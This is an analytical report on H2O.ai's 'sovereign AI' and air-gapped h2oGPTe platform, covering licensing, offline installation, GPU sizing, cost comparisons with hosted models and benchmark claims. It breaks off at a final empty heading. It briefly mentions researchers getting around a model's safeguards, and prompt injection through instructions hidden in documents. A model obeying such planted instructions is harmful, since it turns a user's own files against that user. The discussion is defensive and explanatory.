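# H2O.ai's case for sovereign AI and air-gapped deployment

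## What does H2O.ai sell as sovereign AI, and how does it run without the internet?

H2O.ai, a software company in Mountain View, California, started in 2012 as a maker of open-source machine-learning tools of the kind a bank's analysts use to build a fraud detector. It still sells such "predictive" tools alongside newer products built on language models. Investors including Commonwealth Bank, NVIDIA and Goldman Sachs have put in $256 million, according to BriefGlance's *H2O.ai Targets Sovereign AI for Government with h2oGPTe Super Agent*. The company's language-model platform is Enterprise h2oGPTe, or h2oGPTe for short. Staff use it to ask questions about their organisation's documents and to run agents, which are programs that plan a task, use software tools to do it and return a result. H2O.ai markets the platform as "sovereign AI" to governments, defence bodies, banks and healthcare institutions.

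Most organisations use language models as a service. A hosted frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available, runs on the servers of its provider or a cloud company, and customers send it text over a network through an API (a software interface). The alternative is an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, and anyone with enough hardware can download them and run the model. An organisation that runs the model in its own data centre is running it on-premises, but the machines there can still be connected to the internet. An air-gapped network, in the strict sense, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, though vendors often use the term more loosely.

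### From h2oGPT to the "Sovereign AI Platform"

H2O.ai was arguing for sovereign AI before it used the term. In *h2oGPT*, a technical report the company released in June 2023, Candel, McKinney and colleagues wrote that "every nation, state, and city needs its own GPT". They objected to hosted models because customers must send data to someone else's servers, pay fees that grow with use, accept limited control over the model and put up with outages. As an alternative, they offered a set of open-source programs, along with models of 7 to 40 billion parameters.

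H2O.ai made those models by fine-tuning open models from other groups, the largest being GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-40B. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on a small set of examples, here conversations from a volunteer project called Open Assistant. H2O.ai used a method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each large one. For Falcon-40B, that meant training about 55.5 million of 41.4 billion parameters, or 0.13 per cent. An organisation could therefore adapt a large model to its own style of question and answer with a few processors in hours or days, but it could not make the model much more capable that way. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, Candel and colleagues listed 54.2 per cent for the Falcon model against 86.4 for GPT-4, and they acknowledged that permissively licensed models were less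 capable than some closed ones.

The release's "100% private" document search, a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), has lasted better than its other parts. The software cuts documents into passages, uses a small model to turn each one into an embedding (a list of numbers that roughly captures what the passage is about), and stores the embeddings in a database. When a user asks a question, the software embeds the question too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and gives them to the language model along with the question, so that the model can answer from those passages. All of this can happen on one machine with no internet connection.

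h2oGPTe is the commercial descendant. H2O.ai describes it in *Enterprise h2oGPTe* as an "agentic RAG system": document search with citations, text extraction from scans and forms (using the company's own small Mississippi models), and the H2O AI Super Agent, which comes with nine agent types and 27 tools. The agent side arrived with version 1.6.0 on 31 January 2025, according to the release history in *What's new in h2oGPTe v1.7.x*. That first version already wrote and ran its own code to get through a task.

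Development of h2oGPT, the open-source original, has stopped. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of public code repositories, lists it as archived, with nearly 12,000 stars from users and a last code change on 9 October 2025. Anyone can still download and run it, but a customer who wants maintained software from H2O.ai has to buy h2oGPTe.

H2O.ai also began using "sovereign" more broadly in its marketing over the same period. In April 2026, the press release *H2O.ai Showcases Safe, Secure, and Responsible AI Innovation for Government* described the company as a leader in agentic AI "for on-premise, air-gapped, and sovereign deployments", which treats "sovereign" as one kind of installation among several. By August, *H2O.ai Joins Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) described the company as "the sovereign enterprise AI platform", applying the word to everything it sells.

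### Ownership as the test

*Sovereign AI is Owning your AI* sets out the definition behind this broader use. H2O.ai counts an organisation's AI as sovereign when the organisation owns its agents, models, data and results and can run them anywhere, from a public cloud to an air-gapped room. The company contrasts this with renting a model, which it says leaves customers overcharged, exposed, locked in and unable to inspect the system. Under this definition, AI also counts as sovereign when H2O.ai operates the platform for the customer or when it runs in the hosted government cloud that H2O.ai sells. That cloud has FedRAMP High approval, the strictest security baseline for cloud services that handle the US government's unclassified data.

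H2O.ai does not use the ownership definition everywhere. In the questions and answers on *The Trusted Sovereign AI Platform*, sovereign AI means that models, data and results stay inside the customer's own environment "with nothing leaving your walls", which is a test of location. A bank that runs h2oGPTe in its own data centre and has it send questions to Anthropic's Claude would pass most or all of the ownership test, because it owns its agents and results. It would fail the location test, because its data leave the building with every question. A buyer who takes "sovereign" to mean that data stay in-house could therefore sign a contract that provides only ownership.

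Policy writers use the term more broadly than H2O.ai does. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity "to understand, develop, and regulate" AI systems and so keep control over them. It gives technological, institutional and scientific capability as much weight as legal authority. H2O.ai cites four policy institutes to support its usage and summarises them fairly enough, as describing autonomy across compute, models, data, talent and governance. But it then applies the term to organisations instead of countries, and leaves out several hard requirements that a software licence can't give a ministry, such as a chip industry and a supply of trained researchers.

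The institutes are much more pessimistic about those items than the sales pages are. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, published in February 2026, concludes that sovereignty over the full stack is "structurally infeasible for almost any country", because minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models and talent all have choke points that a few suppliers control. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries reduce their risks through alliances. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), which the Center for a New American Security also carries, argues that a country buying "sovereign AI" from the United States decides how to configure the system and which rules govern it, but the underlying advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or control.

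An air-gapped h2oGPTe fits that description fairly well. Its owner decides who may use it, which documents it reads and what it logs. The processors still come from NVIDIA or a competitor, the models from Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the platform from H2O.ai, a California company. Because the system is isolated, none of these suppliers can see the data or switch off a running model from outside. That may be most of what a defence ministry wants, but it is much less than sovereignty in Carnegie's sense.

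### What the customer owns and what it leases

The two products with nearly the same name have opposite kinds of licence. H2O.ai released h2oGPT under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code without paying, so existing users can keep using it even though work on the project has ended. As a small exception, Candel and colleagues marked versions with 30 and 65 billion parameters as non-commercial because they derived from Meta's LLaMA, whose terms at the time allowed only research.

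h2oGPTe is proprietary. Customers take a subscription, for one year unless the order sets another term, at a price that H2O.ai bases on compute and memory. They receive the program in compiled form and may not reverse-engineer it. When the subscription ends they must stop using it and delete their copies within thirty days, and this holds in an air-gapped bunker as much as in a cloud account. They keep their documents, the outputs and any open-source components they obtained independently. H2O.ai also promises that they keep the weights of models they fine-tune. An agent is a harder case: the customer may own its instructions, but it runs on h2oGPTe, and a customer who let the subscription lapse would probably have to rebuild it on other software.

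Some of H2O.ai's standard terms fit poorly with its sovereign AI pitch. The company can ask customers who run the software on their own machines for a usage report as often as once a month. The report counts processors, servers and users but includes no documents or prompts, and an isolated site has to compile it and transfer it out of its network. Customers may not benchmark the software or publish comparisons, which helps explain why almost all the available performance figures come from H2O.ai. They also may not use the AI features to control systems whose failure could kill people, and the examples given are military and weapons systems, critical infrastructure and medical diagnosis. A separately negotiated contract overrides all these terms, but a defence or hospital buyer would want to read the restriction on use first.

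### Installing it on an isolated network

*Distributing AI Models into Self-Hosted Environments* (McHugh, 2025) gives the fullest public account of an offline installation. It is based on a conversation with Tom Kraljevic, H2O.ai's vice-president of customer engineering. McHugh wrote it for Replicated, which sells the installation tools that H2O.ai uses, so it has a promotional purpose, but it is specific enough to be useful.

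The software arrives as containers, packages that each hold a program and everything the program needs in order to run. A system called Kubernetes starts the containers, restarts any that fail and spreads them across the available machines. Customers who have no Kubernetes of their own get a self-contained version from Replicated in the same delivery, along with Keycloak, an open-source program that handles logins. The language models travel separately, and they pass through a chain of four components:

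1. Someone with an internet connection downloads the model's files, usually from Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, removes duplicate formats and bundles the rest. An administrator inside the isolated network then copies the files into MinIO, which is object storage: a place for very large files that other programs can fetch by name.
2. Model Hub, a component that H2O.ai wrote, reads the files from MinIO and offers them through an interface that imitates Hugging Face's own. Programs that normally fetch a model from the internet can fetch it from Model Hub in the same way.
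3. vLLM, an open-source model server, collects the files from Model Hub, loads the weights into the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) and opens an address inside the network where other programs can send it text.
4. h2oGPTe sends the user's question to that address, together with any passages it has retrieved from the document collection, and shows the user the answer.

Once the bundles are inside, nothing in this chain needs an outside connection.

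The models take a separate route because large ones are impractical to package in a container image, the file from which a container starts. Kubernetes normally copies this image onto the disk of whichever machine will run the program. That works for small models, and Kraljevic's team puts models under about a gigabyte into the image so that the model and the software that depends on it stay in sync. But a large language model can run to hundreds of gigabytes. Kraljevic said that people who try to package one wait 30 to 45 minutes, then the disk fills up and the failure takes a machine out of the cluster. GPU drivers also need planning, because NVIDIA's full installation tool downloads components as it runs. An isolated site therefore has to install the drivers beforehand and use only part of the tool.

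Software written for connected computers also tends to make small outside requests that are easy to overlook. The documentation for the older open-source h2oGPT, on Mintlify, lists several. By default the interface loads fonts from Google and records which buttons users click (but not their text), the database component has its own usage reporting, and one page script may still try to load from an outside server even in the strictest offline setting. These requests fail on a network with no outside connection, but they may get out if a network marketed as "air-gapped" still has one, and the administrator then has to find the settings and firewall rules that stop them.

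Updates have to be brought in the same way as the first installation. SUSE (2026), a Linux company with a competing AI platform, describes a similar routine for its own customers, who download the software on a connected machine, carry it to the isolated network, set up a local store for the containers and load everything into it. The work recurs, as H2O.ai put out at least thirteen releases in the 1.6 series of h2oGPTe between January 2025 and June 2026. The last of them fixed a crash in PDF processing that particularly affected offline sites. The company supports only the current major version and, for up to a year, the one before it, so an isolated customer can postpone updates but not indefinitely.

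Security fixes are harder to deliver to an air-gapped system. The *H2O AI Managed Cloud release notes* (2026) record that in November 2026, after attackers compromised a certificate authority (a company that vouches for the identity of servers), H2O.ai changed h2oGPTe to stop trusting the affected certificates. Customers of the managed cloud got the change from H2O.ai. An air-gapped customer faces less danger from a flaw like that because outsiders cannot reach the machine, but somebody has to carry in any fix it does need. The storage layer has a similar problem, because MinIO archived its open-source repository on 25 April 2026 and stopped maintaining it. Kraljevic had described MinIO as part of the design eight months earlier. Customers can replace it because Model Hub works with any storage that follows Amazon's widely copied S3 interface, and Kraljevic said that a number of them already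 used their own.

### How much hardware the models need

A customer who runs its own models has to buy the machines, and the first constraint is memory. The weights must fit into the memory of the GPUs, and the sum is simple:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At the common 16-bit precision, each model parameter takes 2 bytes of memory. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the open-weight models in h2oGPTe's default list, has 70 billion parameters, so it needs 140 GB. A widely used type of data-centre GPU has 80 GB, so the model needs two. Storing each parameter in 1 byte halves the memory needed but may reduce quality. DeepSeek R1, also in the list, has 671 billion parameters and needs 671 GB even at 1 byte each, which is more than the 640 GB in a standard server with eight 80 GB GPUs.

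| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for weights | Fewest 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 2 | 54 GB | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 1 | 70 GB | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 2 | 470 GB | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1 | 671 GB | 9 |

The figures in the last column are minimums. Some of these models, including R1, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token (the unit of text a model processes, often part of a word). This saves computation but hardly any memory, because the next token may use a different fraction.

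A model needs memory for its weights and, while it writes, for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and each stores two sets of 1,024 numbers per token. At 2 bytes a number, this comes to 80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2, or about 328,000 bytes per token. Two 80 GB GPUs have 20 GB left after loading the weights, enough for at most about 61,000 tokens, shared among everyone using the system at that moment. One person with a few long reports could fill that space, so a department needs more GPUs or a smaller model.

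Newer processors have more memory, and eight NVIDIA H200s, at 141 GB each, hold R1 with room to spare. The constraint is more financial than technical, but the customer has to pay for the hardware before using the model, whereas the provider of a hosted model spreads the cost of the same hardware over thousands of clients.

### Isolation is a setting

The same product connects just as easily to outside model providers. *Enterprise h2oGPTe* lists supported connections to OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Databricks, as well as to a vLLM server that the customer runs. Kraljevic said that even in the offline design, a customer can point h2oGPTe at OpenAI or Anthropic instead of the local server and leave the rest unchanged.

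An administrator who adds a model chooses where it runs by filling in the "Inference Server" field. According to *Configure custom models*, the entry can be a provider's name, such as "anthropic", or the address of a local machine. The default catalogue in *Models* includes both models served by outside providers, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and models that can run locally, such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. H2O.ai tells US federal agencies in *Sovereign AI for the U.S. Federal Government* that the platform can run "with no external APIs", but this describes one configuration of the product.

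A real air gap enforces that configuration physically, because the hosted models on the list can't be reached. An on-premises installation with an internet connection relies on its administrators and firewall to enforce it, but by default h2oGPTe makes a new model available to every role except the administrator's own as soon as the model starts serving. Someone who connects Claude for the press office therefore also gives the legal department access to it, unless they restrict the permissions.

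A model with open weights may still run on another company's machines. During the 1.7 series, H2O.ai added Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B and three of NVIDIA's Nemotron models to h2oGPTe through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models hosted by other companies. A customer could download the same weights and serve them from its own vLLM, but the ready-made connection sends text outside the customer's network. Some of the agent's tools also need the internet. Those in version 1.6.0 included searches of Google, Bing, Wikipedia and scholarly papers, which an air-gapped agent has to work without.

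## Do H2O.ai's arguments against hosted frontier models hold?

H2O.ai's *Sovereign AI is Owning your AI* lists four drawbacks of renting hosted models, which the company's own platform can connect to, and gives each a one-word label. "Rented" means the bill grows with use until it exceeds the value, and the customer keeps none of the learning when the contract ends. "Exposed" means data leave the building, and the vendor or a competitor on the same cloud learns from them. "Captive" means each new workload ties the customer more tightly to one provider's cloud, models and hardware. "Opaque" means customers cannot diagnose, debug or explain a system they do not control, so they cannot answer a regulator's questions. "Exposed" probably matters most to a buyer considering an air gap, but it is also the most overstated.

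### Exposed

A rival could learn from a customer's prompts only if the provider trained a model on them and the model then reproduced something useful to the rival. The big providers' business terms rule out that training by default. OpenAI tells business customers, on a privacy page updated in January 2026, that it does not train on their data unless they agree and that they own their inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the company "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". Google makes its cloud customers a similar promise. Customers cannot inspect a provider's training data, so they have to trust these promises. But H2O.ai describes something that would be a breach of contract as if it were routine, and it gives no example of it happening.

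The argument is stronger when it concerns storage, because a provider can keep a customer's text without training on it. Some business customers had zero data retention agreements with Anthropic, under which the provider discards each prompt and response after handling the request. With the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic began holding all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the new rule overrode these agreements. Anthropic explained that some misuse only shows up across many sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same rule to Fable 5.2, released in November, on every cloud that offers it. The company may keep data longer during a safety investigation or if the law requires it. Customers who stay on older Claude models keep their old terms.

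Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to make monitoring compatible with privacy. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are scheduled to roll out in phases from autumn 2026. They will let customers store the logs in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys, and Anthropic's software will scan the logs and send warnings to the customer's staff. In the meantime, eligible customers can have zero retention on the Fable models for their internal applications. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will not keep their prompts or responses. OpenAI is also testing a system that would send it a narrow safety signal without the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

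A bank that qualifies for these terms can use a frontier model whose provider stores none of the bank's text, but the text still passes through the provider's machines, where an attacker who breaks in may be able to read it. A US court can order an American company to hand over data it holds in Frankfurt. The provider can also change its terms with the next model, as Anthropic did.

In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for air-gapping independently of H2O.ai. They wrote the paper for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, with sponsorship from the US Air Force's AI Accelerator and with military secrets in mind. They recommend isolated systems for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure, because a cloud provider sees every query and because data-protection laws restrict what organisations may send abroad. Their real-world example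 is Samsung, whose engineers leaked source code by pasting it into the public version of ChatGPT, so a business account with no-training terms would have removed much of that risk too.

Viggh and Tsagaratos also count prompt injection and hidden bias among the dangers of cloud models, but an air gap prevents neither. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document and the model follows them. This can work just as well on a file that an analyst carries into an isolated network, although the model then cannot send secrets out. Biases come from training, so a downloaded model has its own. The main advantage of an air gap is that it keeps outsiders away from the data regardless of contract terms. An agency whose documents may not legally leave the building needs that, and better retention terms from OpenAI would not help it.

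### Rented

H2O.ai offers a fixed fee as an alternative to paying per token. *Zero-Dollar Token AI*, a proposal to federal agencies from Carahsoft, which resells H2O.ai's software to the US public sector, lists yearly licences at $250,000 for up to 8 GPUs, $500,000 for up to 16 and $1 million for up to 32. H2O.ai charges nothing per user, query or token, and the price is the same in a cloud or behind an air gap. Packages that include an engineer to set up the system and train staff cost $350,000, $700,000 and $1.4 million. An agency that chooses the on-premises version must also pay for its own GPU servers, electricity and staff, so "zero-dollar" refers only to the lack of a per-token fee.

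Whether this saves money depends on how much the customer uses the system:

break-even tokens per year = fixed yearly cost ÷ hosted price per token

At an illustrative $2 per million tokens, a $1 million licence costs as much as 500 billion hosted tokens a year, or about 1.4 billion a day. Frontier models cost more per token. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In document search, the model reads long passages and writes short answers. If nine tokens in ten are input, the average price is (9 × $10 + 1 × $50) ÷ 10, or $14 per million.

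| Yearly licence | Break-even at $2 per million tokens | Break-even at $14 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 342 million tokens a day | 49 million tokens a day |
| $500,000 | 685 million tokens a day | 98 million tokens a day |
| $1 million | 1.37 billion tokens a day | 196 million tokens a day |

An employee who asks 50 questions a day, at 10,000 tokens each including the retrieved passages, uses half a million tokens a day. The $1 million licence would break even with about 2,700 such employees at the lower price and about 390 at the higher one, if all of them worked every day of the year. If servers, power and staff cost as much again as the licence, the number of employees needed doubles. Agents use far more tokens than people asking questions, which strengthens the case for a fixed fee, but they reread the same material many times, and Anthropic cut the price of rereading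 by 75 per cent with Fable 5.1. In H2O.ai's favour, the licence also covers its predictive tools, which some agencies would otherwise buy separately.

The $2 column is the fairer comparison. Customers can't run Fable on their own servers, so the local system will use an open-weight model. Cloud companies host those models for much less than Anthropic charges for Fable. Most of the saving between $14 and $2 comes from choosing a cheaper model, which a customer can do without buying GPUs.

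This complicates the company's most striking evidence on cost. In May 2026 Sri Ambati, H2O.ai's founder and chief executive, said that some customers use tens of billions of tokens a day and that the company had moved "almost half of them" to small language models on Dell hardware, though it isn't clear whether "them" meant the tokens or the customers. At $2 per million, 10 billion tokens a day cost $7.3 million a year, so a fixed licence could well pay for itself even with the servers included. But these customers switched to smaller models and moved them in-house at the same time, and Ambati didn't say how much each change had saved. The interview, SiliconANGLE's *Dell and H2O.ai target the token-cost problem with vertical AI models* (2026), was sponsored coverage of a Dell conference, though the outlet says that sponsors have no editorial control.

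H2O.ai's complaint that customers who rent a hosted model keep "none of the learning" is true mainly of those who fine-tune. They usually cannot take the tuned weights with them, whereas H2O.ai lets customers keep the weights of models they tune on its platform. Customers who only search documents keep their files and answers either way. h2oGPTe is also sold as a yearly subscription, so customers who own a "sovereign" system still rent part of it.

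### Captive

A customer can limit its dependence on one provider by using software that works with several, such as h2oGPTe. In June 2026, however, customers lost access to two models for a reason unrelated to their software or contracts.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, it received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

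The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. The government had not published the order when Just Security examined its legal basis in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

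Foreign customers had the most reason to worry. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reported during the shutdown that Britain and the European Union had lobbied for exemptions without getting a commitment from Washington. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected customers abroad to find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the US government could disable it.

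At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic turned a nominally voluntary review of new models into a licensing system. Conner's October follow-up, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026), noted that the administration still had not released its framework, so it was unclear which models the rules covered.

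The shutdown is better evidence for the "captive" claim than anything on H2O.ai's page about the four costs, which does not mention it. An open-weight model on an isolated server would have kept running. The practical damage in June was probably modest, since Fable 5 was three days old and Anthropic's other models stayed available. An isolated customer would also have been running a different, usually weaker model all along.

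That customer still depends on the United States, but a cutoff would take longer to affect it. Its H2O.ai licence needs renewing, and the US government could restrict updates to the software and already controls exports of NVIDIA's most advanced chips. Such restrictions would leave the existing machines running, so the customer might have until the licence expired to find a replacement, whereas Anthropic's customers had no notice. A customer who wants more time can keep a spare system ready, built from open-source parts such as vLLM, whose licences do not expire.

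### Opaque

Controlling a system makes it easier to find out what went wrong. Suppose a benefits agency's assistant wrongly tells a claimant that she is ineligible. If the agency runs the model itself, it can look up the question in its logs, see which passages the search retrieved, and rerun the question on the same weights. It may find that the search picked an out-of-date rule book. It can also rerun the question with a thousand different names to see whether the answer changes.

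A customer of a hosted model can also do much of this by logging its own questions, passages and answers. But the provider decides when to retire a version, and after that no outsider can repeat the test. For an agency that may have to defend a decision years later, keeping the old weights is a real advantage.

Explaining why the model gave its answer is much harder. Even with the weights, the agency does not know which of them mattered or what they represent. Researchers can trace some of a model's internal steps, but not reliably enough to give a regulator a full account of one decision. Citations show which passages supposedly support the answer, but the model may have misread or ignored them.

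Carahsoft's proposal makes a narrower claim about explainability than H2O.ai's slogan does. It lists "full explainability" as a feature of the predictive tools, but not of h2oGPTe. With the predictive tools, software can estimate how much each input raised or lowered a fraud score. Because h2oGPTe's own code is closed, part of the system stays opaque even to an organisation that runs it on its own servers.

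### Between a public API and an air gap

H2O.ai compares owning AI with sending data to a vendor's cloud, but buyers have other choices. Google offers its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which a customer can install in its own building and run without an outside connection. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to provide models for the Pentagon's classified systems, and in May the Pentagon made further agreements to bring frontier models onto its classified networks. A defence ministry with enough money and influence may therefore get a frontier model without sending anything over the public internet. It would still be renting the model, and smaller organisations may not be offered the same deal.

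Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards offer banks a less drastic option. They leave the model in the cloud and let the customer hold the logs. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers and worked with an industry group whose members include the security chiefs of Citi, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, an H2O.ai investor. Their interest suggests that some of the banks H2O.ai wants as customers will accept a hosted model if they can control what the provider keeps.

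Organisations that want to run everything themselves can also buy from H2O.ai's competitors. Cohere, a Canadian developer, installs its own language models on customers' servers. DataRobot, which like H2O.ai started in predictive tools, sells an on-premises platform, and Palantir has a joint offering with NVIDIA. Any of them could use the four costs in its own marketing, since these are reasons to choose local AI in general, not h2oGPTe in particular. For a customer outside the United States, Cohere might address the "captive" concern better than H2O.ai does, though it too needs NVIDIA's chips or a substitute.

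### Who runs the safeguards

The providers also have a safety argument for keeping models on servers they can reach. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company refuses to support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. To enforce these limits, OpenAI deploys its models only through the cloud, runs the safeguards itself, and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for forbidden uses. OpenAI can update these classifiers when it discovers a new way around them. The company will not put models on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as drones) because the military could then use them in autonomous lethal weapons.

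OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping customers on the cloud, and outsiders cannot check how well its safeguards work on a classified network. The argument is still serious. Anthropic makes the related point that a thief using an employee's stolen password may look normal in any one conversation, and only monitoring over time will reveal the pattern. But a provider with enough access to stop misuse can also cut a customer off, as happened in June. A customer that isolates its system to prevent a cutoff also loses the provider's protection against misuse.

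On an isolated system the operator has to do this work. h2oGPTe includes guardrails and can detect personal data, but someone at the site must decide what to block, read the alerts, investigate staff who misuse the system and bring in new filters as attackers find ways past the old ones. A defence ministry may already have security-cleared staff for this, but a regional hospital may have nobody. H2O.ai can't do the work remotely on an air-gapped network, and it can't see whether a customer respects the ban on weapons use in its standard terms.

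## How capable is the system without hosted models?

On its home page, *H2O AI Super Agent™ for Sovereign AI*, H2O.ai claims to have built the "World's Leading Deep Research Solution, On-Premise & Air-Gapped". Deep research here means that an agent searches many sources over many steps and writes up what it finds. The page's evidence is a 75 per cent score on a test called GAIA. H2O.ai got that score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hosted model that an air-gapped system cannot reach. The company's other headline scores also came from hosted models:

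| Date | Test | Score | Main model | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | GAIA | 65% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No |
| March 2025 | GAIA | 75% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No |
| March 2025 | GAIA | about 45% | DeepSeek R1 | Yes |
| June 2025 | GAIA | 79.7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No |
| Early 2026 | FutureX | 56.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three attempts | No |
| Early 2026 | FutureX | 51.6 | Claude Opus 4.5, one attempt | No |

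### GAIA

GAIA (General AI Assistants) is a benchmark of 466 questions that are easy to understand but laborious to answer. An agent has to browse websites, open files, look at images, run code and reason about what it finds. One of the easier questions asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. A person needs about five steps to answer a question like that and up to 50 for the hardest. Every question has one short correct answer, so a program can mark the answers. People score about 92 per cent.

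About 300 of the questions form a test set with secret answers. The rest are public, and H2O.ai found that language models had memorised some of them. The company reported its results on the test set, a stricter test than the public questions OpenAI used for its Deep Research agent.

McKinney (2024), in *H2O.ai Tops GAIA Leaderboard*, explained that the 65 per cent result came from running the agent three times on each question and taking the majority answer. A Google agent held the previous record of 49 per cent and, according to *H2O.ai sets the world record in GAIA Agentic AI benchmark with h2oGPTe*, used the same Claude model. Voting may explain some of the 16-point difference, but H2O.ai's agent software probably made a real contribution too. That would help an isolated customer, who can install the agent software but not Claude.

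One line in H2O.ai's announcement of the 75 per cent score reports that h2oGPTe got about 45 per cent with DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. This is the most important comparison for customers who cannot use hosted models. Because H2O.ai measured its own product, the gap of about 30 points, or two-fifths of the score, gives a fair idea of how much performance h2oGPTe lost without hosted models in March 2025.

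It isn't a controlled experiment, though. H2O.ai did not say how many attempts R1 had or which other models were used with it. R1 accepts only text, while some GAIA questions include images or sound. DeepSeek had also trained it mainly to reason through math and coding problems, with little focus on using tools.

The figure is also out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, scores DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 at 142.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 142.0. An open-weight model had therefore matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in general ability about three months after its release. Scores on the text-only part of GAIA support this. Wizwand's *General AI Assistant on GAIA text-only*, a collection of published results, lists DeepSeek-V3.2 at 75.1, GPT-5 at 76.4 and the research model MiroThinker-72B at 81.9. Different teams ran these tests in different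 ways, so small differences mean little, but the gap is no longer close to 30 points.

In a 2024 post, McKinney promised GAIA results with open-source models for on-premises customers. The R1 figure followed three months later, and H2O.ai does not appear to have published a newer score from open weights alone. Nobody else is likely to publish one, because H2O.ai bans customer benchmarks.

H2O.ai no longer leads on GAIA either, although it still claims on its home page that its agent "consistently" tops the leaderboard. The best entry on GAIA's official leaderboard, submitted on 3 June 2026 by the software company CustomGPT.ai, scored 93.36 per cent, slightly above the human score. It combines GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 with two smaller models. Most of the entries just below it, at 90 to 92 per cent, also use GPT-5, according to the tracking site Steel.dev. H2O.ai has estimated that about 5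 per cent of GAIA's official answers are wrong or ambiguous. If so, the top systems have almost reached the highest possible score, and the test is no longer useful for comparing them.

### FutureX

H2O.ai's more recent claims rest on FutureX, a forecasting test created by researchers at ByteDance, Fudan, Stanford and Princeton. *FutureX* (2025) describes software that collects questions about coming events from 195 websites, covering subjects such as elections, share prices and sports results. Agents submit their predictions several days before the outcome, so no model can have memorised the answers. After the event, the system looks up the result and marks the predictions.

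The questions have four levels of difficulty, and the harder ones count for more:

score = 0.1 × level 1 + 0.2 × level 2 + 0.3 × level 3 + 0.4 × level 4

H2O.ai took first place in early 2026 with 56.0 out of 100. Its agent tried each question three times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and combined the answers by voting, ranking and statistical models. Another version used the larger Claude Opus 4.5, tried each question once, and came fourth with 51.6. Repeated attempts probably explain much of the difference. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), voting over three runs raised GPT-5.4's score on old FutureX questions by about 3 points. An isolated customer can do the same with a local model, using roughly three times the compute.

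The questions change every week, so rankings are more useful than scores for comparing different weeks. Chai and colleagues report that H2O.ai had an average rank of 4.5 over four weekly rounds in April and May 2026. On 31 July, H2O.ai announced that it was second on the overall leaderboard, which combines several weeks. By 17 August it was fourth, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to a copy of the official table in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The record is consistently strong, though second, third and fourth place were nearly tied.

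In the August table, Chen and colleagues' own agent came first using GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from China. The agents in third and fifth place also used open-weight models, a small Qwen model and DeepSeek-V4-Flash respectively. So a good agent doesn't need a hosted model to beat H2O.ai at forecasting. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues ran their agent with four different models, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed between 71.5 and 73.0 per cent. It scored 71.9 per cent with the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 73.0 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6.

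### Losing the web

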